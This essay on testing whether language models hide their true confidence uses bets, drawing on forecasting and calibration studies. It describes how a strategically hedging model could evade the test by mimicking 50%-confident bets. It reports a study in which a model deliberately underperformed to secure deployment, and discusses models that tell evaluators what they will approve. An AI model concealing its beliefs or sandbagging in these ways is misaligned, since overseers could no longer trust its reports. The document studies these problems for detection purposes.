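Suppose a model states 50% confidence in each of 200 answers but is privately 85% sure of every one. It understands odds and bets to gain points. In separate conversations, the experimenter offers it bets on its answers, in which it gains one point if the answer is right and loses a varying number if it is wrong. The experimenter also offers bets with the same payoffs on a wheel with known odds. If the model has a hidden belief, four signs of it should appear.

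| Sign | What this model does | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Choices respond to payoffs | Bets when a mistake costs 1.5 or 4 points, declines when it costs 9 | A habit of answering |
| Sensible gambling at known odds | Bets on the wheel only when the odds make it worthwhile | A taste for risk, or indifference to points |
| Revealed confidence above stated confidence | Stops betting somewhere between thresholds of 80% and 90%, after stating 50% | An honest report of 50% |
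| Accuracy that matches revealed confidence | Gets about 170 of the 200 answers right | Overconfident betting |

Accuracy matters because a bet can reveal a false belief. If the model had got only 100 answers right, its stated 50% would have been accurate and its bets overconfident. It might still have believed what it bet on, but stating 50% would not have concealed any knowledge. High accuracy without the bets is not enough either, because a model can be right 85% of the time and sincerely rate its chances at 50%, like a student who does better in an exam than they expected.

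Even all four signs together don't show that the hedging is strategic, because fine-tuning may have taught the model to write modest numbers. Strategic hedging depends on a reward, so the experimenter should also vary the reward. Some prompts could say, for example, that a reviewer will mark down answers that sound too sure. If the model is hedging strategically, its stated confidence should fall in those conversations, while its bets, made in separate conversations, stay the same.

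### A large gap without a hidden belief

GPT-5-nano's results on Humanity's Last Exam might seem to show that it understates its confidence. It stated about 51% confidence on average, yet it usually answered even when the penalty made answering worthwhile only at 91% confidence or higher. If each answer were a bet, the signed gap would average about 40 points, more than in the invented example.

But GPT-5-nano's choices barely changed with the penalty. A model that answers when a mistake loses 100 points should be at least 99% sure, so if its answers were treated as bets, GPT-5-nano would seem almost certain of most of them. Wang and colleagues' scores imply that only about one in ten of the answers it gave was right. Its stated confidence of 51% was therefore much too high, and a hidden confidence of 99% would have been even further off.

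Its policy consistency, the share of decisions that fitted its stated confidence, was 0.58 across all the penalties but only 0.19 at penalties of 10 and above. This also suggests that the model answers out of habit. A model that nearly always answers, without weighing the risk of being wrong, will seem consistent when the threshold is low and inconsistent when it is high.

So GPT-5-nano shows one of the four signs, the gap itself, and clearly lacks two others. Wang and colleagues did not test how it gambles at known odds, but even a good result there would not show that the model understates its confidence, because the gap comes from insensitivity to the penalty.

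### Do models understate their confidence?

When models hedge unprompted, they do not seem to understate their knowledge by much. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions in two versions. One version was complete, and the other left out the question's main subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe referred to him only as "this chief". Two raters marked each answer as right or wrong and noted phrases such as "I think" or "might".

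Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. If the models had mostly been hedging on answers they knew, the two rates should have been about the same. A model may have known some of the roughly 72 correct answers well, out of some 200 hedged ones, but "might" is hardly an understatement for answers that are right 36% of the time.

Missing hedges were a much bigger problem. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. The wording barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers when they had to guess which chief a question meant and 22.3% when the question was complete, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

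The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The labels are also less reliable than they look. The raters agreed only moderately about hedges at first, then agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

Forecasting provides better evidence of understatement. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs OpenAI's o3 model, with access to news searches, ten times on a question and combines the forecasts. They report that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, perhaps 60% for an event whose true probability is 85%. They think the likely cause is training on human ratings of the models' answers.

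Their remedy, a form of *Platt scaling*, pushes every forecast away from the middle:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

The adjustment uses a = √3, which turns a forecast of 60% into 67% and one of 70% into 81%. On a set of ForecastBench questions, it cut the average quadratic loss from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The value of a came from earlier theoretical work, not from fitting it to these questions, so the improvement is not an artefact of fitting. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and of 60% to 80%. The original forecasts were therefore too close to 50% on average.

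Averaging can make a forecast too cautious, though, even when each run reports its confidence accurately. Suppose five of the ten runs find a decisive news article and give 95%, while the other five miss it and give 55%. The average is 75%, which is too low given the article. The 0.1140 is the loss for an average of ten runs, so some of the improvement may come from correcting for the averaging.

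The same adjustment improves the forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The best value of a was 1.72 for them and 2.27 for the AI system. The AI system's higher value could reflect some extra caution in the models, but most of the need for sharpening is evidently not unique to AI.

Alur and colleagues also publish two extracts from o3's reasoning as examples of hedging. In one, o3 estimates whether a swimming world record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month, and opts to "shave the probability from 98% to 97%" to hedge against unknown risks. This is about as explicit as a model's hedging gets, but it may also be a real drop in confidence, since unknown risks are a reason to be less sure. A bet could hardly distinguish the two, because the experimenter would have to find the model's switching point to within one percentage point.

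In the other, o3 lowers a forecast about a bond index from 62% to 60%, citing the risk of higher interest rates and a historical rate of about 61%. The index did rise, but a single rise doesn't show that 60% was too low.

Results from *Prophet Arena*, a forecasting test built on prediction markets, seem to show the same caution, but they could also arise because the models are less informed than the market. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that later happened, and Llama 4 Scout's forecasts were hesitant even when the market was almost certain. Looking only at events that happened makes any less informed forecaster seem underconfident. If a market correctly gives half of all events a 90% chance and the other half 10%, its average forecast for the events that happen is 82%. A forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds apart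 and honestly says 50% every time will average 50% on those same events.

The models in Prophet Arena did see the market prices and still gave different forecasts. The forecasts alone cannot show whether the models privately agreed with the market and wrote something milder, or sincerely doubted it.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports the largest understatement. When given a narrative prompt, two Claude Sonnet models assigned a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time. Yet the models in the study were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. If changing the prompt can turn a model from overconfident to underconfident, an experimenter has to decide which of its stated probabilities to compare with a bet.

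These forecasting results compare stated confidence with what happened. They show that models sometimes state probabilities too close to 50%, but none of the studies offered the models bets to test whether they privately held stronger beliefs. The only forecast that Platt scaling can't improve is one of exactly 50%, because the formula leaves it unchanged. A bet could in principle help here, since the side a model prefers would show which way it leans.

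### When would a strategic hedger take the bet?

A model that hedges for a reason will also have a reason to avoid being caught. It should bet on its true belief only if the expected gain from the bet is greater than the expected cost of contradicting its hedge. For an even-money bet, this condition is

v × s × (2p − 1) > d × C,

where s is the stake, v is how much the model values each point, p is its private belief, d is the chance that someone notices the contradiction, and C is what the model loses if they do.

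Suppose a model is 90% sure of a claim but states 50%, and it can stake one point at even money. Betting has an expected gain of 0.8 points (0.9 minus 0.1). Suppose also that there is a 50% chance (d) that someone notices the mismatch, and that the model then loses the equivalent of two points (C). The expected loss from being noticed is 1 point, which is more than the expected gain, so the model declines the bet and still states 50%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured d or C for a real model.

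The bet should pay slightly less than even money, because a model that sincerely believes 50% is indifferent to an even-money bet and can accept it without contradicting itself. If a win pays 0.9 points on a 1-point stake, the sincere model expects to lose 0.05 points and should decline. A hedger that privately believes 90% still expects to gain 0.71 points. Accepting therefore contradicts a stated confidence of 50%, and the lower payout only slightly reduces the hedger's incentive to accept.

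Raising the stake to two points at even money doubles the expected gain to 1.6, which is enough to outweigh the downside in the illustration. But this works only if the model values the points. If v is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero at any stake. A larger stake may also attract more attention, which raises d, and a risk-averse model may decline the bet even if it isn't hedging.

The method also affects how much a model loses by understating its confidence. A matching lottery gives only a weak incentive for honesty, since the model above would lower its chance of winning by just eight percentage points if it reported 50% instead of 90%.

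A single fixed choice gives the model a much stronger reason to stop hedging. The experimenter could let the model choose between winning the prize for a right answer and winning it with a known chance of 55%. To stay consistent with its stated confidence, the model has to take the 55% lottery, which lowers its chance of winning by 35 percentage points, from 90%. An experimenter who suspects a particular hedge may therefore do better with a few choices just above the stated confidence than with the full procedure.

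No choice of odds helps if the model also bets as if it were less confident than it is. It can work out how a model with 50% confidence would bet, and bet the same way. Its revealed confidence will then be 50%, the signed gap will be zero, and the model will look honest and uncertain to the experimenter. The model loses only the prizes it gives up by betting this way.

Models can deliberately underperform when the prompt gives them a motive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a model that was given the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored worse than without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The experimenters supplied both the goal and the threat, so this is not evidence that models do the same unprompted. But a model that will give up right answers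 in order to be deployed could presumably give up winning bets as well.

If the model deliberately answers wrongly, its low accuracy will match its understated confidence, and neither the bets nor the answer key will show a problem. In the experiment, the model's written reasoning revealed that it was underperforming on purpose, so reading that reasoning would have been a better test than any bet.

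Separating the bet from the question about confidence makes the test harder to detect. The bet could be part of an ordinary task, such as deciding whether to pay for a second opinion. This helps with a model that adjusts its behaviour only when it detects an evaluation, but not with one that treats a whole topic cautiously in every setting.

Bets are therefore best suited to catching a hedge that is only a way of speaking. If training has taught a model to write "50%" on certain topics but hasn't changed its decisions, the model won't weigh the risk of contradicting itself when offered an attractive bet, and its choice should reveal its higher confidence. Bets are least likely to expose a model that has a strong reason to conceal its confidence.

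### Can training make the payoff real?

A prompt can only promise a model points for its bets. One way to give a bet consequences is to train whatever places the bet on the payouts, since training changes the model.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, do this in a system called WALLA, which combines forecasts from several models. Each model submits a forecast and a wager w, and larger wagers give a forecast more weight in the combined result. Once the outcome is known, the payout is

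w × (s − b − c × w),

where s is the score of the model's own forecast, b is a score based on the other models' forecasts, and c sets a charge that rises with the size of the wager. If the model expects to beat the others by A on average, its expected payout is wA − cw². The best wager is A/(2c), or zero if A is negative. With c = 0.5, a model that expects an advantage of 0.2 should wager 0.2.

A separate small network, not the language model, sets the wager. It takes as input the language model's internal activations after the model has processed the question, and it learns from past payouts how much to stake. The language model stays frozen, so its forecasts do not change.

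The learned wagers contained information that was absent from the forecasts' confidence. In one test, four copies of a small medical model answered biomedical questions, and one copy, chosen at random each time, also received a relevant research abstract. Weighting the copies equally gave 71.7% accuracy, weighting them by confidence gave 79.2%, and weighting them by wager gave 87.0%.

Another test used artificial forecasting problems in which the extra evidence often made the informed copy less certain. That copy always ranked last when weighted by confidence and first when judged by its wagers. A forecaster that has learned that an event is close to a coin toss should sound unsure about the event but still bet that its forecast is better than the others.

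This is useful for combining forecasts, but it means that a wager measures a model's expected advantage over other models, not the probability of a claim. A forecast of exactly 50% on a yes-or-no claim gets the same quadratic score whether the claim is true or false. If the other models also forecast 50%, the expected advantage is zero, so the best wager is zero whether the model's actual confidence is 50% or 90%. The wager therefore can't reveal understated confidence in this case.

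WALLA would not remove a hedge, because it trains a second network to bet and does not change the language model. If that network bets heavily on a claim to which the model gives a cautious forecast, the model's activations contain information that the forecast leaves out. But the network learned to use that information from the outcomes of earlier questions, so its bets do not show that the language model itself uses the information or would act on it.

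Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the language model itself and reward the confidence it states. Their reward is one point for a right answer minus the quadratic loss on the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This avoids the problem described earlier, in which too large a reward for accurate confidence gives a deliberately wrong answer the higher expected reward. A model that is 90% sure but states 50% expects 0.65 points instead of 0.81, and training repeats that loss on thousands of questions.

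Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, left an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The new reward cut the gap to 3 points, while accuracy hardly changed (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under ordinary training).

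On six sets of unfamiliar questions, the average gap was 21 points with the new reward and 46 with ordinary training. The new reward still helped, but the gap was seven times as large as on the questions used for training. The untrained model and the ordinarily trained one were both overconfident, so these results show that the reward can correct overstatement. It should also correct understatement, because the quadratic loss penalises errors in both directions, but the experiment did not start with a model that understated its confidence.

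If a model hedges only out of habit, training it with a scoring rule seems a more direct remedy than offering it a bet. The training changes what the model says on questions with known answers, but it could leave the model's decisions unchanged. An experimenter could use the test from Yamin and colleagues to check whether the trained model's choices still help predict the right answer once its stated confidence is known.

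Training a language model to bet could teach it to bet with one level of confidence and state another. Suppose one part of training rewards winning bets and another rewards modest language. A model that is 90% sure then does best by betting at 90% and saying 50%. Training doesn't push the bets and the statements to agree, because it rewards them in different settings. This could help an experimenter, since the bets would reveal the understatement, but only if the model bets the same way on new questions as it did in training.

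### Bets on questions that people cannot check

Supervisors most need to know what a model believes about questions whose answers they can't check themselves. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training based only on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee that the model will honestly report its beliefs about such questions, even if every piece of feedback during training is correct.

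Their argument compares two models. An honest model gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer it expects the evaluator to approve. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and never makes a mistake on the training examples. Both models then give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't favor either one. If the code later has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest model reports it and the simulator calls the code correct.

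Suppose the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern a model can learn. Under the assumptions of the proof, every model that earns the highest possible reward is then an evaluation simulator, because honest answers lose points wherever the engineer is predictably wrong.

Bets face the same difficulty, because someone has to settle them. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a proof is valid but thinks there is an 80% chance that a human judge will reject it. At even money, betting on the proof loses 0.6 points on average for each point staked, and betting against it gains 0.6. A model trained on payouts from such judges would therefore bet against the proof, despite being 90% sure that it is valid. Its revealed confidence would measure how likely it thinks the judge is to accept the proof, so the signed gap could be negative even if the model had understated its confidence in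 the proof by stating 50%.

The theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator. It assumes that the training method does not favour any kind of model among those that do equally well on the training questions, but real training methods may favour one kind for other reasons. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use a model's internal activations as well as its behaviour.

Friedl and colleagues also define honesty as giving the most likely answer, not as reporting a probability. A model that names the right answer but claims to be 50% sure when it is 90% sure would count as honest under their definition. Their proof therefore does not directly address understated confidence, but it is relevant because a score for stated confidence, like a score for an answer, depends on an evaluator who may be wrong.

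They also explain why scoring rules and auctions do not solve their problem. Both use a payment to make honesty worthwhile for someone whose preferences are already fixed, and only when the payment is made. An auctioneer learns what a painting is worth to a bidder because the winner gets the painting. Training aims to shape the model's preferences so that it answers honestly when asked with nothing at stake, and even a bet that worked perfectly would show only what the model believes when there is a bet.

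A test can also miss a hedge even when the outcome is judged correctly. Yamin and colleagues, whose tests cannot rule out deliberate deception, describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove a reported belief than to proving it. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. A model that says 50% and bets as though it were 50% sure meets both of their conditions, whatever its actual confidence. A model that hedges only in words can fail, because its choices will help to predict which answers are right.

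No published study appears to have offered bets to a model that was known to hedge strategically. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments with models deliberately built to have hidden knowledge, and the same approach would suit betting tests. Developers could take a model that is right 90% of the time on some topic and train it with rewards for claiming 50% confidence. One version could get the reward in every conversation, so that hedging becomes a fixed way of speaking. Another could get it only when its bets match the claim, which would give it a reason to bet as if it were 50% confident.

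The experiment would also need a model that says 50% on the topic because it is right only half the time. Offering the same bets to all the models would show how many hedging models the test identifies and how often it wrongly flags an honest one. GPT-5-nano's answers suggest that false positives could be common if the test relies only on the gap.
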